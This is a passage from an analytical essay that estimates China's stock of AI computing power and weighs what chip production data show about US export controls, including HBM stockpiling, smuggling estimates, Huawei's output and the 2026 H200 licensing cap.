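| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total adds the low ends together and the high ends together, as in Epoch AI's range for Google's TPUs. If the four errors were independent, the range would be about 2.2 million to 4.0 million. They may not be, because companies that can't smuggle enough chips have more reason to rent them abroad.

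Production counts support only part of this total. Huawei's chips make up 78% of the Chinese-made compute, and Zakaria took the Huawei numbers from Epoch AI. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Huawei's output at 180,000 H100e in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The figures for smuggling and remote use come from simulations based on far weaker evidence. One report about a plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised Zakaria's smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

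More than a third of the total is also compute located outside China and used remotely. Without it, the count is 1.8 million H100e, about 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI's study of customs records and Chinese production found that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China. The two results agree well, but they cover different periods, and both probably rely on Epoch AI's numbers for Huawei.

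A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that gave the country's AI compute as 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100e if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or 800,000 if it is for 8-bit.

### How much does the agreement show?

Corvino's calculation, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do.

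1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other services need 237,000 H100e running all the time.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so these services need 431,000 H100e installed.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilization, it needs another 128,000 H100e.
4. The two add up to about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that this is 20% of all the chips China has, which gives 2.8 million.

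Corvino's last step assumes 20%, which multiplies the preceding result by five. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. That range covers nearly all of Zakaria's, so the two estimates would have overlapped almost regardless of Zakaria's result. At 15%, Corvino's total would have been 3.7 million, and the match would not have stood out.

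Dividing by 20% also seems to count idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all chips that are active at a given moment, but the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle between user requests and between training runs. The compute in use is 237,000 H100e for services and, averaged over the year, 34,000 for training. Dividing the total, 271,000, by 20% gives 1.4 million, about half the published result.

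The 20% utilization rate looks low. Epoch AI's figures suggest that 60 to 80% of the world's AI compute sold by the end of 2025 was installed by then, despite rapid growth. If China is similar, a 20% rate would mean that only a quarter to a third of its installed chips are busy at any moment, well below the 55% that Corvino uses for chips serving users. Epoch AI also reports that large AI data centers typically draw 60 to 80% of their power capacity, though this is only a rough guide to utilization because idle chips also draw power. A higher utilization rate would lower the demand-side total further.

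The workloads could also be larger than Corvino thinks. Corvino is least confident in the 45,000 H100e for surveillance, military and industrial uses, which leave few public traces. Corvino's training estimate starts from the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and adds 50%, on the assumption that Chinese companies understate their use. The agreement at 2.8 million is therefore weak evidence for that number. Zakaria's count is better supported, especially for chips inside China, and the demand-side estimate mainly shows that known workloads don't require a much larger stock.

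Supply data are more useful for limiting forecasts of demand. In one of Corvino's scenarios, use of AI services grows fivefold in 2026 and China's stock reaches about 11 million H100e by the end of the year. That would require China to add more than 8 million H100e in twelve months, over nine times Huawei's estimated output for the year.

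## What can supply data show about export controls?

Supply data can be used to detect large shifts in who buys scarce parts, set an upper limit on estimates of how many accelerators China could have built, and test some of the conditions the US attaches to chip sales. They are much less useful for showing where finished chips end up or what would have happened under another policy.

### Stockpiling in the world total

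The clearest signal comes from the last quarter of 2024, when the four big American designers didn't use $2.65 billion of HBM, 36% of the world's supply. Samsung reportedly shipped 7 million stacks to China that December, which explains much of this gap. The unexplained share fell to 15% once the US controls took effect.

The fall in unexplained HBM spending in early 2025 is better evidence of stockpiling than the unexplained 36% share itself. According to Epoch AI, the four designers used 64 to 68% of the world's HBM throughout 2024, so about a third was unexplained in every quarter. But the dollar value of the unexplained HBM rose by about $1 billion in the fourth quarter, from $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion in the third, and then fell by $1.7 billion in early 2025. About $1 billion of that drop came from the whole market contracting. Since the four designers were buying more at the time,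 the market had probably lost another large customer.

The four designers used $12.1 billion of HBM in 2024, which leaves a remainder of $6.3 billion. China's entire stockpile of 13 million foreign stacks was worth $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion, at 16 GB a stack and $12 to $15 per gigabyte. Even if Chinese companies bought all of it in 2024, more than half of the remainder has another explanation, such as designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, memory held by manufacturing partners, or errors in the estimates. The evidence that China was stockpiling therefore comes from the export reports and the timing of the controls, since the remainder alone is not enough to show it.

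Epoch AI also sorts memory by chip designer rather than by destination. Nvidia sold about 350,000 H20s, its weakened chip for China, in the same quarter, and Epoch AI counts their memory as Nvidia's.

Smuggling on the scale Epoch AI assumes would not show up in the world total. In its 2025 scenario, smuggled memory let Huawei save enough of its stockpile for 150,000 Ascend 910Cs. Assuming an 80% packaging yield, a price of $15 per gigabyte, and that Huawei got 80% of the smuggled memory, the smuggled HBM would be worth about $450 million, an eighth of the $3.6 billion that was unexplained that year.

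### Smuggling inferred from distributors' revenue

Analysts have looked for smaller flows in the accounts of two companies that sell Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday. Patel and colleagues allege that the two supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. The US ban covers HBM sold separately, so attaching it to a cheap chip could have avoided the rule. The revenue figures alone can't prove the allegation.

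Both companies publish their revenue every month. Epoch AI treats any revenue above a normal level as sales of smuggled memory:

smuggled memory in GB = (revenue − normal revenue) ÷ price per GB

Suppose a distributor that normally takes in $50 million a month reports $200 million. If the extra $150 million came from smuggled memory sold at $15 per gigabyte, the distributor sold 10 million GB of it. If 80% went to Huawei and 80% of Huawei's packages work, that is enough for 50,000 910Cs. If the distributor's legal business had grown to $100 million, the estimate would fall to 33,000. If instead the smuggled memory sold for $31 per gigabyte, the estimate would be 24,000.

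The method has become less reliable since the memory shortage began. Prices of ordinary DRAM have risen several-fold, so even an honest memory distributor would report a jump in revenue. Some of the extra money could also have paid for the attached chips and their packaging.

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate "highly speculative". In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal after its exposure by their reporting, but they said there could be others. Epoch AI's 2026 total still includes 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with newly smuggled memory. These make up about 5% of the 1.5 million Ascends in its estimate, but a quarter of the 950DTs.

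### How many chips would Huawei have made without controls?

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all of China's advanced logic, compared with about 300,000 using only Chinese HBM. They concluded that export controls had been effective. But the 5 million figure is the most that China's logic supply would allow, and reaching it would take much more than ending the HBM controls.

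At an 80% packaging yield, 5 million 910Cs need 12.5 million good logic dies. The same analysts conservatively estimate that SMIC's advanced capacity will rise from 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month during 2026, for a total of about 630,000 wafers that year. Each wafer has room for about 77 dies.

| Share of dies that work | Wafers needed | Share of SMIC's advanced capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 902,000 | 143% |
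| 30% | 541,000 | 86% |
| 50% | 325,000 | 52% |

Epoch AI's illustration for Huawei's phone chips implies a yield of 18%. At that yield, SMIC could not make enough dies even if it made nothing else. Patel and colleagues must have assumed a higher yield, a large contribution from Huawei's own factories, or both. They also argue that Huawei could stop making phone processors at SMIC, since other Chinese phone brands can still buy processors from TSMC.

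If as many 910Cs as Blackwells fit on a packaging wafer, Huawei would need about 37,000 wafers a month, which was TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2024. Huawei would probably need fewer, because the 910C's logic dies are smaller than Blackwell's, but nobody has published evidence that China has packaging lines on this scale.

Memory is the weakest part of the counterfactual. Five million 910Cs would use 50 million HBM stacks, nearly four times the whole foreign stockpile. At 16 GB each, those stacks would hold 800 million GB, or 24% of the roughly 3.4 billion GB that will be made worldwide in 2026. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in the December 2024 rush were only 18 to 22% of that quarter's market. Huawei would have had to take a larger share than that all year, when SK Hynix and Micron had already sold out. Samsung was the most likely supplier because it was struggling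 to sell its HBM to Western designers at the time of the stockpiling, but by 2026 it had other customers.

**Demand.** At Huawei's 2025 average price of $9,200 a chip, 5 million chips would cost $46 billion, almost four times the AI chip revenue the company expects for 2026. Chinese companies want more computing power than they can get, so they might have bought that many. But if the US had also lifted its controls on Nvidia's chips, many of them would have bought from Nvidia instead. McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls.

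A more realistic counterfactual removes only the HBM controls and gives Huawei a plausible share of the world's memory. A tenth of the 2026 supply would be enough for 2.1 million 910Cs, and a twentieth for 1.1 million. The figure of 300,000 for Huawei's actual output is also too low, because it excludes other memory the company found, including the slower DRAM in its 950PR. Actual output in 2026 is more likely to be 1.1 to 1.3 million.

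| Comparison for 2026 | Without HBM controls | With them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | over 5 million | 300,000 | at least 4.7 million |
| Huawei gets 10% of world HBM | 2.1 million | 1.1–1.3 million | 0.8–1.0 million |

The second row is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100e of computing power without the controls and 720,000 to 880,000 with them. On these assumptions, the HBM controls cut Huawei's output roughly in half, a large effect but much smaller than the seventeenfold one in the first row. With 5% of the world's memory, the difference in chips would disappear, although more of Huawei's chips would have fast memory.

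Neither row covers a world with no controls at all, in which Huawei could have kept buying logic from TSMC and SMIC could have bought better lithography machines. Huawei's chips would then have been faster and more numerous. But China would have had less reason to pay for its own HBM industry if it could have imported all the HBM it wanted. Production counts can't show how much CXMT would have built in that case.

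### Does an H200 for China cost an American customer a chip?

In January 2026 the US began reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set the conditions in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). A seller must certify that exports won't delay any American order for its advanced chips beyond normal lead times, and won't divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

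Epoch AI suggests using part counts to evaluate this condition. The 700,000 H200s that Nvidia held at the end of 2025 are a useful test case. The table shows the parts they used, before packaging losses, and how many B300s those parts could have supplied.

| Input | Used by 700,000 H200s | Enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 700,000 | 350,000 B300s |
| Packaging | 28,000 wafers | 392,000 B300s |
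| HBM | 99 million GB | 343,000 B300s |

By every measure, making one H200 displaces about half a B300. The packaging figure overstates the number of B300s displaced, because Hoppers use CoWoS-S, which had spare capacity in mid-2025, while Blackwells need CoWoS-L. By the end of the year, memory was a tighter constraint than packaging.

Exporting chips from stock takes no capacity from anyone in 2026, because Nvidia had already used the parts for them when the rule took effect. A seller could truthfully certify this, provided no American customer wanted the same H200s. But making a million new H200s would use about 4% of the world's 2026 HBM and 3 to 4% of TSMC's CoWoS wafers, and the same memory would be enough for 490,000 B300s. Because HBM is sold out and packaging capacity limits TSMC's customers, Nvidia probably could not make that many H200s without delaying someone's order.

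The rule's clause on diversion mentions only foundry capacity, so it doesn't cover HBM, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron don't make in foundries. Only the clause on delays covers memory, and it is harder to check from outside because world totals don't show whose orders were delayed.

It is also unclear how closely officials examined the certifications. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler, who heads the bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

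### How large is the export cap?

The rule also limits exports of a chip to half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The rule's introduction states this limit in units, while the binding text states it in total processing performance. The two limits are the same for a single model because every unit has the same performance.

Nvidia must tell the US government how many H200s it has shipped to American customers, but it doesn't publish the number. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 1.37 million H100s and H200s worldwide from October 2024 to September 2025. Most were probably H200s. Sales before and after that period would add to the total. Estimating US shipments from these figures requires an assumption about what share stayed in the US.

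| H200s sold worldwide | Cap if half went to US users | Cap if three-quarters did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 250,000 | 375,000 |
| 1.4 million | 350,000 | 525,000 |

The cap is therefore probably between 250,000 and 525,000 H200s, less than Nvidia had in stock. It would also have ruled out the 3 million H200 exports in 2026 that McGuire warned about before the rule came out, because Nvidia would first have had to ship 6 million to American customers. Huang counted only 4 million Hoppers sold outside China in total.

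Sellers applied to export 3.4 million chips, far more than the cap would allow, and the bureau approved more than 879,000, according to records the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives a partial breakdown of the approvals, with 272,000 Nvidia chips for Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, and 300,000 AMD chips for four other buyers.

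The Nvidia number is above the lowest cap in the table and below the other three, though approvals missing from that breakdown could raise it. The AMD number is harder to explain, because AMD would have to ship 600,000 of one model to American users to export 300,000 of it. AMD's accelerator revenue was about $7.2 billion in 2025, which would be only 576,000 chips worldwide even if they had all sold for $12,500, the price of the older MI300X. Perhaps the approvals cover several models, or the bureau checked each license against the cap separately and AMD could never have used them all.

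Actual exports stayed far below any of these limits. The released tables, from May 2026, list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews' *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported scrutiny from both Beijing and Washington that month. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that China approved its first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August, but that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

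Sales then picked up briefly. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hoppers to China in its latest quarter, then stopped shipping them even though it still had US approval. At $25,600 each, that is about 94,000 chips. With at most 35,000 from the quarter before, the total is fewer than 130,000, about half of the lowest cap in the table.

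### The dispute over Huawei's output

McGuire reads Huawei's low output as evidence that the controls are working. Even in McGuire's high case, where Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, its computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Production data support the first part of this argument, that Huawei's output is low. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is just under 4% of Nvidia's computing power, the same as in McGuire's high case, although Epoch AI assumes half a million fewer chips.

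Low output doesn't show that export controls caused it, because SMIC was behind TSMC before the controls and large dies are difficult for any new process. The parts that Chinese buyers stockpile, design around or ask for are better evidence of which controls hurt them. Chinese companies rushed to buy HBM before the deadline, Huawei designed a chip around slower memory, and Beijing asked for looser HBM controls in trade talks without asking for TSMC access or lithography tools, according to Patel and colleagues.

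Opponents of the controls argue that Washington underrates Chinese capacity, and production counts can test this directly. Washington has erred in both directions. Kessler's upper limit of 200,000 Ascends for 2025, which the government used to defend the controls, was about a quarter of what IDC later counted. Within six months, White House officials had also used a figure that was much too high, a "few million" 910Cs, when they loosened the controls by approving H200 exports.

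The other argument is that controls push China to replace American chips sooner. Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kessler made a related argument for the Commerce Department in January, saying that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

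Chinese designers' growing share of their home market is weak evidence for Huang's argument, because their share rises when Nvidia leaves, even if Huawei makes no more chips. Output from Chinese-made parts is a better measure, and it has grown slowly. Epoch AI expected Chinese HBM to supply only 240,000 Ascends in 2026, and most of those may arrive late. If CXMT reaches the 100,000 HBM wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecasts for the end of 2028, Huang's argument will look stronger, though it would still be unclear whether the controls caused the increase.

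Patel and colleagues think China's drive for its own chips began before the controls and would continue whatever Washington sold. Beijing's refusal of most H200 deliveries in 2026 fits that view. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips. McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get something better. The US then offered the better H200, and China's refusal of most of those chips counts against his explanation, unless Beijing was holding out for Blackwells.

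Part of Huang's argument is about software, which chip counts don't measure. Epoch AI points out that controls push more AI work onto Ascends, and the developers who do that work find faults that Huawei can fix. If Huawei's software improves this way, each chip will do more useful work without any change in the production figures.

### Compute that part counts miss

Production data include smuggled Nvidia accelerators but don't show that they ended up in China. Nvidia records a sale, perhaps to a company in Singapore, and the memory and packaging in each accelerator count toward the world total. The data also include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, without showing who uses them. ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips and remote use together make up more than half of China's computing power, so even a perfect count of Huawei's output would miss most of what the controls are meant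 to limit.

Rented chips matter for training models as well as for everyday use. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance trained its Seed models on an American cloud in the United States. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell systems, possibly in data centers outside China. Patel and colleagues saw one advantage for the US in renting, since it can cut off access later.

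Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required data centers to have a license to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

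The investment bank Jefferies expects the new rules to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion of data-center revenue in 2027, according to Technopolis News. If 84% of that is computing hardware, as in late 2025, the loss equals roughly 0.9 to 1.2 million B300s at $43,000 each. Huawei will make about as many accelerators in 2026, but a B300 is several times as fast as one of Huawei's. This is an upper estimate of the Chinese demand involved, because some of the lost sales would be to customers with no connection to China, but even half of it would be far more computing power than Huawei produces.

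A count based on SMIC and CXMT also leaves out new suppliers, including Huawei's own factories and the packaging companies that are learning to make the vertical wires in HBM. Their output won't be visible until chips appear, but their equipment purchases are visible earlier. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up 27% from the year before. Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond dies directly to wafers, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, since the same machines can stack memory or logic and may take years after purchase to produce good chips.
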